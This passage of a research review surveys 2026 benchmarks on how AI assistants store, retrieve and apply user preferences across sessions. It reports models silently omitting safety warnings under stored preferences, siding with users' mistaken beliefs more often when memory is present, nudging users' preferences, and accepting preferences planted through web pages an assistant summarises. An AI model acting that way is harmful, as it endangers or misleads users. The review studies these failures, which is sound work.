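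Nearly every model was more consistent with retrieval than with summaries. This may be because a model can word a summary differently or select different details on each run, whereas the retrieval system always returns the same passages for the same request. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it matters for stability because even if summaries work better on average, the assistant could still treat the same user differently depending on how a particular rewrite turned out.

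Scores also tended to fall over a user's first ten tasks, both with memory and with the full history. Chen and colleagues attribute the decline under memory partly to early mistakes that later updates carried forward. Duan and colleagues explained LifeSim's flat lines the same way. The decline with the full history shows that longer or harder contexts also contribute. Supplying the true preferences raised the average for Claude models to only 51.2%, so much of the difficulty has causes other than memory.

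A worked case shows how the summary can help. The user, a 26-year-old official in the Chinese city of Jinzhou, switches from spicy food to light Cantonese dishes in March 2027 of the simulated timeline, starts to like durian in the summer and gives up pork late in the year. The June summary described her as having moved entirely to light Cantonese food. For the same task, the retrieval system returned orders for hotpot and hot-and-sour noodles from 2026. Those orders closely matched a request about food, and nothing in the system marked them as out of date.

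In September, she asks for a bowl of *tong sui*, a Cantonese sweet soup. Two shops, rated 5.0 and 4.0, sell the same durian version. She likes durian and orders only from shops rated at least 4.3, but her request mentions neither preference. With the summary, the assistant had both preferences and chose the shop rated 5.0, as it did with the full history. With retrieval, it had the durian preference but not the rating requirement, and it ordered from the shop rated 4.0 without checking.

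The summary did better in this order because it included the rating rule. Retrieval did not return the rule because it was unrelated to soup. The rule had been stable for months, so the summary's advantage did not come from tracking a change. The June example is better evidence about changing preferences, since there the summary had replaced an old taste that retrieval kept returning.

Over this user's 20 tasks, the summary's average reward was 0.18 higher than retrieval's, equivalent to between three and four more successful tasks. This gap is several times the usual one across all users, so the case is unusually favourable to summaries. Chen and colleagues also chose these tasks because the methods diverged on them. The case shows that a rewritten summary can follow a real shift in taste over many months, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

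Summaries may look better in VitaBench 2.0 than in HorizonBench because users state some of their preference changes outright. In another published example from the benchmark, a user remarks that only watermelon tea still tastes refreshing and tells the assistant to prioritize it from now on. A summary writer can record a change like this easily, though some changes in VitaBench 2.0 are less visible.

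### From a week to a quarter

Longer histories contain more changes to track. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduces Memora, a benchmark built around ten simulated users followed for a week, a month or a quarter. The users have about 22 sessions a day, or nearly 2,000 in a quarter. More than a third of the memory operations in a quarter are updates or deletions.

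Their scoring penalises answers that mention information the user has withdrawn:

score = max(0, P − λ(1 − F))

P is the share of required current facts that the answer includes, F is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out, and λ is the proportion of the question's criteria that concern outdated facts. Suppose a question has four current facts and two outdated ones, and an answer includes three of the current facts and one of the outdated ones. Then P = 0.75, F = 0.5 and λ = 2/6, so the score is about 0.58, whereas a conventional measure would give 0.75.

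MemoBase, which stores a profile of the user, is the closest of the six tested systems to a preference summary. It had the best score for recommendations after a week, 68.9 out of 100, but this fell to 58.5 after a month and 45.6 after a quarter. Its score for recalling stored information fell from 43.6 to 15.2. Across the six systems, the average penalty for outdated information rose from 18.2 points to 29.5 on a combined scale of 300. When Uddin and colleagues read 25 faulty recommendations from the best-performing system, they traced 16 to an outdated preference and seven to preferences the system had only partly retrieved.

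All six systems used GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, to write their answers, so the scores are a poor guide to current products. *When Memory Spans Months*, a post by Genies, the company behind the benchmark, adds results for four models from 2026, but for only one simulated user. These models read as much of the conversation history as they could and had no separate memory.

Their scores did not fall steadily with time. Without extended reasoning, Claude Fable 5 scored 22.5 for recall after a week, 26.4 after a month and 22.1 after a quarter, while its recommendations improved from 48.0 to 64.9. GPT-5.5's recall scores were 14.9, 27.0 and 22.2. With only one user, differences of this size may not mean much. The scores also can't show that the models kept track of changes, because a model can't repeat an outdated preference it never sees. Uddin and colleagues found that longer histories overflow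 a model's context, and old preferences drop out along with everything else. The steady decline is therefore established for the older memory systems, and there is no comparable test of a profile maintained by a 2026 model.

### Changes that the assistant causes

These benchmarks all treat a change in the user as a fact that the memory should adopt. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) also accounts for the cause of the change. A user may change their mind because of new evidence, or because the assistant has been nudging them. If Nadia starts flying because the assistant keeps suggesting flights, a summary that records "now prefers flying" describes her behaviour accurately but is a poor guide to what she wanted.

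The benchmark has 2,400 series of 10–50 sessions, and human annotators scored the user's views after every session. Myakala and colleagues report a trade-off between following real revisions and resisting drift. With retrieved sessions in context, GPT-4o scored 0.83 on following revisions and 0.61 on resisting drift, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 and 0.81. But across all seven models, those that did better on one measure also tended to do better on the other, so the evidence for a trade-off comes mainly from GPT-4o.

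The drift measure is also doubtful. It compares the direction in which the model's estimate changes with the direction in which the user's actual view changes. If the user's view has not changed, the published formula gives a perfect score of 1 however far the model's estimate has drifted. The reported scores are well below 1, so either the users' views did change in these sessions or the calculation differed from the formula. The distinction between changes users make on their own and changes the assistant induces is still worth testing, because a summary that records only the latest preference cannot represent it.

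## Where preferences are lost between the conversation and the answer

Even after a user has revealed a preference, the system can lose it in writing, retrieval or application. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes a way to measure each loss, which is to replace one part of the system at a time with a perfect one and repeat the same questions. Let A<sub>1</sub> be the accuracy when the system searches its own memory, A<sub>2</sub> the accuracy when a perfect search picks entries from that same memory, and A<sub>3</sub> the accuracy when the model reads the original passages that contain the answer. Then

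retrieval loss = A<sub>2</sub> − A<sub>1</sub>

writing loss = A<sub>3</sub> − A<sub>2</sub>

application loss = 1 − A<sub>3</sub>

If the three accuracies were 40%, 55% and 90%, for example, retrieval would account for 15 points of the loss, writing for 35 and application for 10. When the model always sees the full summary, there is no search step to replace, so the researchers check whether the summary contains the answer. They count a writing error if the answer is missing and a reading error if it is there.

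Studies disagree about which step causes the most failures. *DynamicMem* attributed over 93% of failures to what the memory system delivered, but in *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), 61–62% of the errors made with Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem came after the system had retrieved the right memory. The main cause also varies by system. When a memory conflicted with other evidence, A-Mem had retrieved what it needed in 74% of its errors, while LightMem had failed to retrieve it in 96%. In *Mem2ActBench* (2026), where agents use memory to fill in the details of a software command, missed retrieval was the largest cause of failure even in strong systems, but failures to use retrieved evidence became more common as the memory systems improved.

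### Reconstructing the user from the memory

*MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the memory itself instead of later answers. Each of its 50 simulated users has 31 hidden traits: seven skills, seven areas of knowledge, seven past episodes, five beliefs about themselves and five preferences for how an assistant should help. For each trait, a model writes an everyday request that should bring the trait out without naming it. Another model, which sees only the request, flags it for rewriting if the wording gives the trait away. A request for help keeping "better track of service calls" would fail this check because it reveals that the user keeps careful records.

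Each user brings all 31 requests to an assistant with a persistent memory. Afterwards, GPT-5.4-mini receives the memory and the name of one trait, and describes the user on that trait in at most 15 words or answers "unknown". A judge model compares the description with the hidden one and gives a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, where 0.75 means that the core is right and only minor details are missing. The recovery score B averages the five categories equally:

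B = (B<sub>skills</sub> + B<sub>knowledge</sub> + B<sub>episodes</sub> + B<sub>self</sub> + B<sub>preferences</sub>) / 5

Ma and colleagues reconstruct every trait twice, once from the whole memory and once from the five entries that the system's own search returns.

| Memory | Tasks completed | Recovery from whole memory | Recovery from top five entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 0 | – |
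| Raw conversation | 99.9% | 0.624 | 0.503 |
| A-Mem | 99.9% | 0.611 | 0.540 |
| Mem0 | 99.9% | 0.613 | 0.473 |

The assistant without memory failed only one of its 1,550 tasks, and the assistant with Mem0 failed two. Ratings of how well the replies suited the users also barely differed, at 4.59 out of 5 without memory and 4.62–4.66 with it. None of the requests depended on an earlier session, so an assistant could satisfy them all without learning anything about the user.

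More surprisingly, in the scores for the whole memory, the raw conversation beat A-Mem and Mem0 by only about 0.01, even though it discards nothing. What those two systems discarded can therefore explain very little of their shortfall from a perfect score. The comparison is slightly uneven because each assistant held its own conversations, but it seems more likely that the users did not reveal enough or that the model reconstructing the traits failed to infer them.

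Ma and colleagues investigate every trait that scores below 0.75. A judge model first decides whether the request could have brought out the trait. If it could have, a judge reads the transcript and decides whether the user revealed enough to infer the trait. If the user did, the case counts as a memory failure. Otherwise, the judge decides whether the assistant never approached the topic or the user said too little about it.

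When the memory was the raw conversation, 982 of the 1,550 traits passed the threshold. Of the other 568, the judges classed 481 as memory failures, 43 as unsuitable requests, 41 as topics the assistant never approached and three as users saying too little. "Memory failure" is a misleading label here because the memory contained every word. The fault must lie either in the reconstruction or in the judge's opinion of what the user had revealed. People checked 30 cases labelled as memory failures across the study and confirmed in 22 that the user had revealed enough, so most of the 481 failures seem to be failures of inference.

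In one case, the hidden trait was hard enough to infer that even a careful human reader might have missed it. A student asks for help with a school worksheet and likes the suggested line "I don't have to know it yet. I just have to find it." The trait is that the student once realised that asking questions helps more than pretending to understand. Given the raw conversation, GPT-5.4-mini answered that the student "gets clarity from concrete examples and marked clues", which scored 0.25.

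Memory systems lose some individual traits when they write their notes. One user, described as "quietly fair, by-the-book", asked for help with a disagreement over a home repair and wanted agreements, invoices and dates set out without blame. GPT-5.4-mini recovered a sense of practical fairness from A-Mem's notes but answered "unknown" when given Mem0's.

Limiting the search to five entries had a larger effect than the choice of memory system. The number of recovered traits fell from 982 to 682 with the raw conversation, from 961 to 628 with Mem0, and from 950 to 769 with A-Mem. The evidence for most of the lost traits was still in memory, but the search did not return it.

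Preferences about assistance were the easiest traits to recover, scoring 0.76–0.77 from the whole memory and 0.72–0.74 from the top five entries. Past episodes scored 0.42–0.45 and 0.24–0.35, respectively. Ma and colleagues explain that people readily mention the tone, format or level of detail they want while getting help. To recover an episode, the memory has to link an event to what it meant for the user.

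This is encouraging for preference summaries, but the scores are probably somewhat inflated. The model that created the users included only traits on which they had a clear stance, and the traits never changed. The score without memory is zero because GPT-5.4-mini answers "unknown" when it has no evidence, so zero is not the chance level. A guess such as "prefers short, practical answers" might earn partial credit for many users. With Claude models as judges, recovery from the whole memory fell to 0.57–0.59, but the same systems still scored highest.

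### Knowing a preference and acting on it

Suppose a user asks an assistant to polish an email that happens to mention a peanut allergy, and the memory system records the allergy. In a later session, the user asks for a Thai dish, and the assistant suggests pad thai with crushed peanuts. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) uses this example to show why recall is not enough. The system stored the allergy, so the failure must lie in retrieving or applying it. If the user asked directly about allergies, the assistant might well give the right answer.

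Feng and colleagues therefore test each of 1,000 preferences twice, in separate sessions. The "Know" test asks for the preference directly, as in "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The "Act" test presents a request in which the preference should matter but does not mention it, such as planning a spring picnic. GPT-5 judges both. In the Act test, it compares the reply with one from the same model without memory, and passes it only if it takes the preference into account in a way that the other does not. The utilization rate is

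U = N<sub>both</sub> / N<sub>Know</sub>

where N<sub>Know</sub> is the number of preferences that pass the Know test and N<sub>both</sub> is the number that pass both tests.

The preferences belong to 50 simulated users from PersonaMem-v2, each with about 80 short conversations. Feng and colleagues prepared three versions of the conversation that reveals each preference. In the first, the user states the preference outright; in the second, it comes up in passing, like the allergy in the email; and in the third, the user's behaviour implies it. The table shows six of the 16 systems, with utilization averaged over the three versions.

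| System | Recalled when stated | Recalled when mentioned in passing | Recalled when implied | Utilization rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, full history | 83.7% | 9.1% | 11.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, keyword search | 86.7% | 16.8% | 13.7% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, search by meaning | 97.6% | 20.0% | 39.7% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mem0 | 97.7% | 30.9% | 52.3% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o, full history | 99.0% | 37.2% | 60.7% | 32.1% |
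| Gemini 3.1 Flash, full history | 99.5% | 56.1% | 80.9% | 57.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest utilization rate, at about two-thirds. Recall was worst for preferences mentioned in passing, probably because the rest of the conversation was about something else. None of the four answering models passed more than 3% of the Know tests without seeing the conversations, so guessing explains almost none of the recall.

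Mem0 raised GPT-4o-mini's utilization rate from 16.3% to 54.6%, with the same model writing the answers. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the two rates cover different sets of preferences. With the full history, GPT-4o-mini recalled only 91 of the preferences mentioned in passing, and these count as much in the average as the 837 it recalled after a direct statement. But Mem0 also raised recall, so the model evidently acted on many more preferences in total.

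A likely reason is that a short fact is easier to act on than a long conversation. In a small experiment, Guo and colleagues found that Mem0 and plain retrieval both worked well when users stated their preferences directly, but Mem0 lost less when they expressed them indirectly.

To locate the remaining failures, Feng and colleagues took all 722 cases in which the assistant with Mem0 passed the Know test but failed the Act test. They repeated the Act test with the original conversation in the prompt, and again with a plain statement of the preference. The assistant passed with the conversation in 30.7% of cases, which they call retrieval failures. In another 53.0%, which they call comprehension failures, it passed only with the plain statement. It failed even with the statement in the other 16.2%, which they call application failures.

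Some of the failures labeled "comprehension" may be retrieval failures. The assistant had already answered a direct question about each of these preferences, so Mem0 had presumably extracted most of them. But a request for a picnic, for example, may not have retrieved the stored fact about an allergy. Because the experiment supplied the raw conversation instead of the stored fact, it doesn't show whether the assistant failed to retrieve the fact or failed to use it. It does show that a plain statement of the preference often works when the source conversation doesn't. Some of the 722 cases might also have passed on a second attempt with no extra help.

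Feng and colleagues warn that assistants make least use of preferences about health and emotional difficulties, but this applies more to the older models than to assistants in general. It holds for GPT-4o and for GPT-4o-mini with Mem0, which used 44.8% of the health preferences it recalled and 58.4% of the neutral ones. The two strongest models show the opposite pattern for health. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 71.3% of the health preferences it recalled and 57.1% of the neutral ones, and Gemini 3.1 Flash used 61.8% and 51.6%.

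The Act test may also be too strict. The judge is told to fail a reply with memory if it shows no difference from the model's ordinary reply, but the ordinary reply may already suit the user. Some of the third that Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed may therefore have been good answers.

### Remembering the task but not how the user wanted it done

The 99-session test *Why Bother Me Again?* covers preferences on 14 aspects of assistant behaviour, such as reply length, whether the assistant may act without approval and whether it should contact the user unprompted. Each user has one setting for work and one for personal life. Users never name a setting and only react to what the assistant does. In the final tests, the assistant must choose a setting explicitly, so the researchers can score its choice separately from its reply. Random choices would be right 45.2% of the time.

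| What the assistant had | Correct settings chosen |
|---|---|
| No memory | 49.6% |
| Search over raw messages | 49.9% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% |
| MemOS | 50.0% |
| Memory file, shown in full | 59.2% |
| The correct setting, stated in the prompt | 99.0% |

These are averages over four users and four models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol. The three systems that rely on search did no better than having no memory. In a sample of prompts the researchers inspected, only 7 of 334 from these systems contained an applicable preference, compared with 60 of 111 from the memory file. The search mostly returned records of what earlier tasks were, who was involved and when they took place, but not how the user had wanted them done.

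In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder from the assistant. All the memories contained the objection. When the assistant later had to decide whether to contact this user on its own initiative, the search over raw messages returned the reminder without the objection, and Mem0 and MemOS returned other events. In all three conditions, the assistant chose to contact the user. With the memory file, which included the objection, it correctly chose not to.

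This seems to conflict with the results of Ma and colleagues, who recovered preferences about assistance well from only five entries. The difference is probably in the search query. Ma and colleagues searched for the trait by name, much as a Know test does. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, the systems searched with the user's latest message, which concerned the task. A message about a delivery date has little in common with an old complaint about reminders, even if the assistant should act on that complaint next.

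### What a summary shown in full can and cannot fix

*LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) measured how often search misses evidence from conversations on other subjects. Each of its 1,936 requests depends on an unstated fact about the user. For instance, a good workout routine depends on the user's age, which may have come up only in a chat about something else. On the 895 hardest requests, the top five search results included a relevant conversation at most 3% of the time. This is close to a worst case, because the experimenters chose relevant conversations that least resembled the request and surrounded them with irrelevant ones that resembled it most.

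In a smaller version with 50 conversations per user, they removed the search and gave four models different amounts of help.

| What the model received | Replies that fitted the user |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 42.7–47.4% |
| The user's messages from all 50 conversations | 49.0–57.2% |
| The revealing conversation or conversations | 70.5–80.4% |
| The fact itself, stated outright | 94.5–96.4% |

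A correct summary entry states the fact directly, so the model doesn't have to search old conversations or interpret them while answering. In practice the benefit would be smaller than in the table, because the model would see the entry among many others.

However, the summary writer still has to infer the fact without seeing the request. Even with both the request and the revealing conversation, the models produced a fitting reply only 70.5–80.4% of the time. A summary writer can see more evidence in later sessions, but if it misses the fact each time, showing the summary in full won't help.

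The memory file in *Why Bother Me Again?* suggests how much can be lost when a model writes a preference summary. The file is effectively such a summary, since a model condenses older conversation into it and the assistant reads all of it. Yet 51 of the 111 sampled prompts contained no applicable preference. Each preference had come up in several sessions, and annotators who checked a sample of these agreed 99.3% of the time that the user's reaction conveyed it. Some of the latest sessions may not have reached the file yet, but the model writing it must have left out many of the missing preferences.

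An entry that is present doesn't guarantee the right choice either. Suppose that the assistant did no better than without memory whenever the file lacked the preference. Its accuracy x when the file did contain one would then follow from

0.592 = 0.54x + 0.46 × 0.496

which gives x ≈ 0.67. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, but it is well below the 99% reached when the prompt stated the correct setting. Some entries may have been outdated or vague, and in some cases the assistant carried a preference from work into personal life or the reverse.

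Showing the model the whole memory also requires the memory to be short. Ma and colleagues tested a fourth memory system, Mem-T, which stored an average of 471 entries of about 1,000 characters each. For most users, this was more than GPT-5.4-mini could process at once, and recovery fell to 0.13 with the whole memory, compared with 0.465 with only the top five entries.

A summary can't contain a preference that the user never had reason to reveal. Ma and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to classify the failures, and it classified 9% as cases where the assistant never approached the topic. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the share was about 25%. Asking the user a question would recover some of these preferences, but rewriting the summary wouldn't.

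A summary also doesn't ensure that the model will follow a preference it has identified correctly. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, the models had particular trouble with five settings, including short replies and answers without reasons. When the prompt stated the correct setting, they chose it 96% of the time, but only 59% of their replies followed it well. In one test, a model correctly chose to hide its reasoning, then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons.

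## When a stored preference is applied where it does not belong

A summary can record a preference accurately and still lead to a bad answer if it doesn't record when the preference applies. Suppose Nadia's summary includes the line "likes short answers". When she asks for restaurants in Lyon, a list of five names is more useful to her than several paragraphs. But if she loses power in a storm and asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain, a short answer may omit the danger of carbon monoxide.

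In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) put this question to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose memory recorded that the user had a petrol generator and an attached garage. With only those facts, the model wrote 333 words and began by warning the user never to run the generator indoors or in the garage. When the memory also included "Prefers short, simple answers", the model wrote 23 words and still told the user to keep the generator at least 20 feet from the house. With a stricter entry that also ruled out warnings, the whole answer was "Under an eave or awning." Brevity alone did not force the model to leave out the distance, since the 23-word answer included it.

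### How often critical information disappears

Cahyono's benchmark has 100 everyday decisions in 25 domains. Each has one to three stored facts that create a risk, a question that doesn't mention the risk, and two or three critical items that the answer should include. Only the memory's description of the user's preferences or character changes between conditions. The user may have asked for short answers or described themselves as anxious and bad with numbers. The model may also have inferred such a trait from a remark in an unrelated chat, or an outsider can plant a preference in a web page that the user asks the model to summarise.

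Two judge models check each answer. An item counts as missing only if both find it absent, and the omission counts as silent only if neither sees any sign that the answer leaves something out. The main score is silent omission under memory (SOM). It averages R, the share of answers with at least one silent omission, over the four routes into memory:

SOM = (R<sub>stated</sub> + R<sub>trait</sub> + R<sub>inferred</sub> + R<sub>planted</sub>) / 4

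The table gives R for three conditions, then the main score with and without the planted entries.

| Model | No preference stored | "Prefers short, simple answers" | Trait inferred from another chat | SOM | Average without planted entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14% | 59% | 24% | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6% | 17% | 11% | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 7% | 22% | 12% | 0.19 | 0.14 |
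| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 13% | 8% | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3% | 10% | 6% | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The sevenfold spread in SOM partly reflects how readily each model accepts planted entries. Without them, the range narrows to 0.08–0.35, and DeepSeek does about as well as GLM. The short-answer column is the most relevant to an ordinary preference summary. With that preference stored, every model made more silent omissions than with no preference stored. Depending on the model, 78–96% of the answers that missed a critical item under this preference gave the user no hint of the omission.

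Answers written with a stored preference or trait were 14 points more likely overall to miss a critical item, but most of that gap comes from differences in length. When Cahyono compared answers of equal length, the gap was only 3 points, although it was 10 points for Gemini.

When a summary writer infers a trait from a user's remark, it can lose the remark's scope. After a user mentioned being anxious and hopeless with numbers during an unrelated task, GPT-6 Luna saved a general instruction to use gentle language and avoid making tasks feel overwhelming. The harm from such notes is less certain, because omissions clearly increased only for DeepSeek when compared with the same chat without the remark.

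A preference for short answers can also lead the model to make a choice that the user should make. In 20 of the scenarios, the right answer depends on the user's priorities, as when a parent asks whether to fly or take the train with two young children. The models almost always explained the trade-off when no preference was stored, but with a stored preference, Gemini chose an option without explaining the trade-off in 38% of answers and DeepSeek did so in 33%.

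Cahyono tried two remedies in a harder test, where the memory described an anxious user who liked brevity and the user also asked for a simple answer. The first, a one-line instruction not to omit anything important and to admit any omission, cut silent omissions to 2–8%, but Gemini still missed a critical item in 58% of its answers, down from 68%. The second had the model list the essential points without seeing the user's profile, then write a simple answer around them. This lowered the share of answers missing a critical item to 44% for Gemini and from 47% to 19% for DeepSeek. The second remedy probably works better because the preference can't influence which points the model treats as essential.

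It is unclear how much harm the omissions cause. When GPT-6 Luna read the answers and made a plan as the user, 20–23% of the plans were harmful or uninformed in every condition. But a capable model can supply a missing warning from its own knowledge, which a first-time generator owner may not be able to do. The critical items came from a model, and their only human reviewer, Cahyono, is not an expert in the 25 domains.

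### Measuring right and wrong use together

A test that counted only misuse would reward a model for ignoring its memory. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, therefore measure both kinds of use. Their ten simulated users each have five preferences about style, such as jokes, emojis or a nickname, and the models write to 39 formal recipients on their behalf. A user who enjoys jokes in everyday chat would not want them in a letter asking a court clerk for more time. Three annotators judged which preferences suited each message, and the benchmark keeps only unanimous verdicts. The two measures are

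misapplication rate = unsuitable preferences applied / all unsuitable preferences

appropriate application rate = suitable preferences applied / all suitable preferences

The table shows six of the ten models, including four that Yoon and colleagues retested with an instruction to leave out unsuitable preferences.

| Model | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable preferences applied | Unsuitable, with the instruction |
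|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.9% | 53.0% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 61.2% | 40.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.4% | 74.3% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3% | 41.0% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 38.5% | – |

All ten models could list the stored preferences when asked, so forgetting does not explain the errors. Over-application also made some of the messages worse. Gemini 3 Pro's average task-completion score fell from 4.86 to 3.75 out of 5 when its memory included preferences, while GPT-5.2's did not. A model like Gemini 3 Pro might gain little even from a summary it wrote and revised well, which is another possible explanation for the differences between models discussed earlier.

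Yoon and colleagues conclude that models which follow preferences more closely also misapply them more. Their comparison of models supports this only weakly. The correlation between the rates of appropriate use and misapplication is 0.49 across all ten models, but 0.07 without Mistral 7B. Five models applied 87–89% of the suitable preferences, yet their misapplication rates ranged from 41% to 86%. Switching on step-by-step reasoning raised both rates in two model families, which is stronger evidence because it compares each model with itself. However, the instruction cut Gemini 3 Pro's misapplication rate by 74 points and its appropriate use by only 4, so a model can reduce misapplication without losing much appropriate use.

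Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, tested newer models on preferences about content, such as food and films. Each of their 1,227 pairs combines one preference and one request with two situations, only one of which suits the preference. For example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In one situation, the user's wristband has plenty of credit, and in the other it has only enough for the self-serve urn. Use<sup>+</sup> is how often the model uses the preference where it fits, and Use<sup>−</sup> is how often it does so where it does not fit. Then

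selectivity = Use<sup>+</sup> − Use<sup>−</sup>

Each pair contains one situation where the stored preference applies and one where it does not. A pair counts as a success only if the model handles both situations correctly, so a model that always uses the preference scores zero, as does one that never uses it. The models first chose from four prepared replies, then wrote their own in a separate test.

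| Model | Use<sup>+</sup>, choosing | Use<sup>−</sup>, choosing | Pair success, choosing | Preference used in both situations, writing | Pair success, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4% | 11.5% | 66.4% | 88.7% | 9.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 76.0% | 18.3% | 59.5% | 83.6% | 10.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2% | 14.7% | 57.9% | 71.0% | 17.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 75.1% | 18.4% | 58.4% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
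| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9% | 22.9% | 57.9% | 75.1% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.4% | 23.0% | 55.2% | 81.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 71.6% | 20.3% | 54.1% | 81.2% | 12.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 75.1% | 57.4% | 23.6% | 92.0% | 3.6% |

PairPref supports the BenchPreS claim when models write their own replies, but not when they choose from replies they are given. When models chose a reply, right and wrong use were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.09. Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3, for example, had the same Use<sup>+</sup>, but Grok's Use<sup>−</sup> was three times GLM's. When models wrote their own replies, the correlation was 0.96 across the six models for which Lu and colleagues give both scores. GLM-5.3 was highest on both, and GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.5 Flash were lowest on both. Six models is a small sample, but the written test is closer to normal use, since users normally receive written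 replies.

The scoring of written replies may be somewhat harsh. In the coffee example, Claude Opus 5 correctly chose the cheaper coffee from the list, but in its own written reply it advised skipping the urn and visiting another shop later. Lu and colleagues count this as a failure, though someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might welcome the advice. They also exclude replies that offer one option for each situation, although such replies can be a sensible way to handle uncertainty. These cases are unlikely to explain why models used the preference in both situations in 71–92% of pairs.

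A stricter instruction helped less here than in BenchPreS. With it, GPT-6 Astra used the preference in both situations in 54% of pairs, down from 71%. A letter to a court clerk makes the norm obvious, but the model has to work out what a low balance on a wristband implies. Filtering memories by topic would not help, because a classifier that saw only the preference and the request marked the preference for use in both situations in 99.4% of pairs.

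Recording where a preference applies could help if the software or the model then used the preference only there. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, the memory file helped assistants follow changes in a preference, but it did not help them tell a user's two contexts apart because it stored the preference without its context. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) grouped the same memories by area of life instead of putting them in one long list. This reduced leakage between areas by an average of 8.8% across seven models. The gain is modest, and designs that store scope explicitly might improve on it.

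### When a preference competes with evidence

*MemSyco-Bench* tests a broader problem, in which an assistant gives a user's past views or tastes more weight than the task allows. The table describes its five tasks and gives the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash with four kinds of memory.

| Task | What the assistant should do | Full conversation | Plain retrieval | Mem0 | A-Mem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
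| Objective facts | Ignore the memory: liking a city doesn't make it a capital | 61.7% | 59.3% | 63.4% | 61.1% |
| Scope | Set a taste for concise writing aside when a team report needs detail | 79.0% | 79.0% | 28.0% | 83.0% |
| Conflict with evidence | Rank a laptop with better specifications above the user's favourite | 59.7% | 84.3% | 41.7% | 82.6% |
| Replaced preference | Follow the current preference instead of the old one | 77.7% | 78.3% | 56.9% | 73.4% |
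| Valid preference | Use the preference to improve advice | 60.3% | 49.0% | 55.3% | 58.3% |

The model answered 74.3% of the factual questions correctly without any memory, and all four kinds of memory made it less accurate. It sided with the user's mistaken belief 18.7% of the time without memory and at least 32% of the time with it. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports a similar rise in such failures among assistants with memory, from 19.3% to between 37.5% and 44.9%.

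Mem0 scored low on scope mostly because of errors other than over-applying the preference. Accuracy was 51 points lower with Mem0 than with the full conversation, but the share of answers that wrongly followed the preference was only 4 points higher. Mem0 probably lost some of the report's requirements, so the assistant failed even when it did not over-apply the preference. Accuracy alone would therefore greatly overstate Mem0's problem with scope.

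### Stored traits and open-ended advice

Over-application is harder to detect when a question has no correct answer. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFTLENS*, collected 422 requests for advice in which the asker's identity should not matter. They put each question to a model with and without a personal detail such as age, occupation or disability. Another model labelled every step of the stated reasoning with one of 11 kinds of value, such as preventing harm or attending to feelings. They then compared the two sequences of labels:

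drift = mismatches in the best alignment / length of the longer sequence

A model might normally reason about harm, then practical steps, then other people. If it starts with feelings instead of harm when given the personal detail, one of the three steps has changed and the drift is 0.33.

Fang and colleagues found that personal details significantly increased drift in all four models, but meaningless additions, such as filler words, did not. On a related measure that also reflects how often each value appears, the effect size (Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations) was 0.35–0.49 for GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1, and 0.75–0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-4B. Disability and being transgender were usually among the details with the largest effects.

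These are medium to large shifts, but the experimenters placed the detail directly before the question, so a single line in a long summary may have less influence. Human raters found the affected answers less helpful and more distracted, although different reasoning isn't necessarily worse.

Training reduced drift in three small models. At best, it fell from 0.242 to 0.204 in Qwen3-4B, from 0.249 to 0.215 in Phi-4-mini and from 0.309 to 0.186 in Gemma2-2B. No method was best for all three, and some had drawbacks. The version of Qwen3-4B with the least drift fully followed 46.8% of instructions in a separate test, down from 52.9%. A model's reasoning varies between runs even without memory, so some drift would remain even if training removed all of memory's effect, and these figures do not show how much of that effect is left.

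### The case for applying preferences broadly

A user who asks for short answers usually wants most answers to be short. An assistant that is too cautious about using stored preferences can force the user to repeat the request, which memory should prevent. In MemSyco-Bench, telling DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate improved its handling of conflicting evidence by 31.6 points when the model had the full conversation, but reduced its accuracy in using valid preferences by 13–21 points across the memory systems tested. In PairPref, the stricter instruction made seven of the eight models less likely to choose the preferred option where it did fit.

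The benchmarks also probably include far more cases where a stored preference doesn't fit than ordinary use does. In BenchPreS, on average, 3.3 of a user's five preferences don't suit a given message, and in PairPref the preference is unsuitable in exactly half the cases. A model that over-applies preferences in these tests might therefore annoy its users only occasionally in ordinary use.

How much caution is sensible depends on the cost of a mistake. Let p be the chance that a preference fits the request, b the benefit of applying it when it fits, and h the harm of applying it when it does not. Applying it is worthwhile on average when pb > (1 − p)h, or

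p > h / (b + h)

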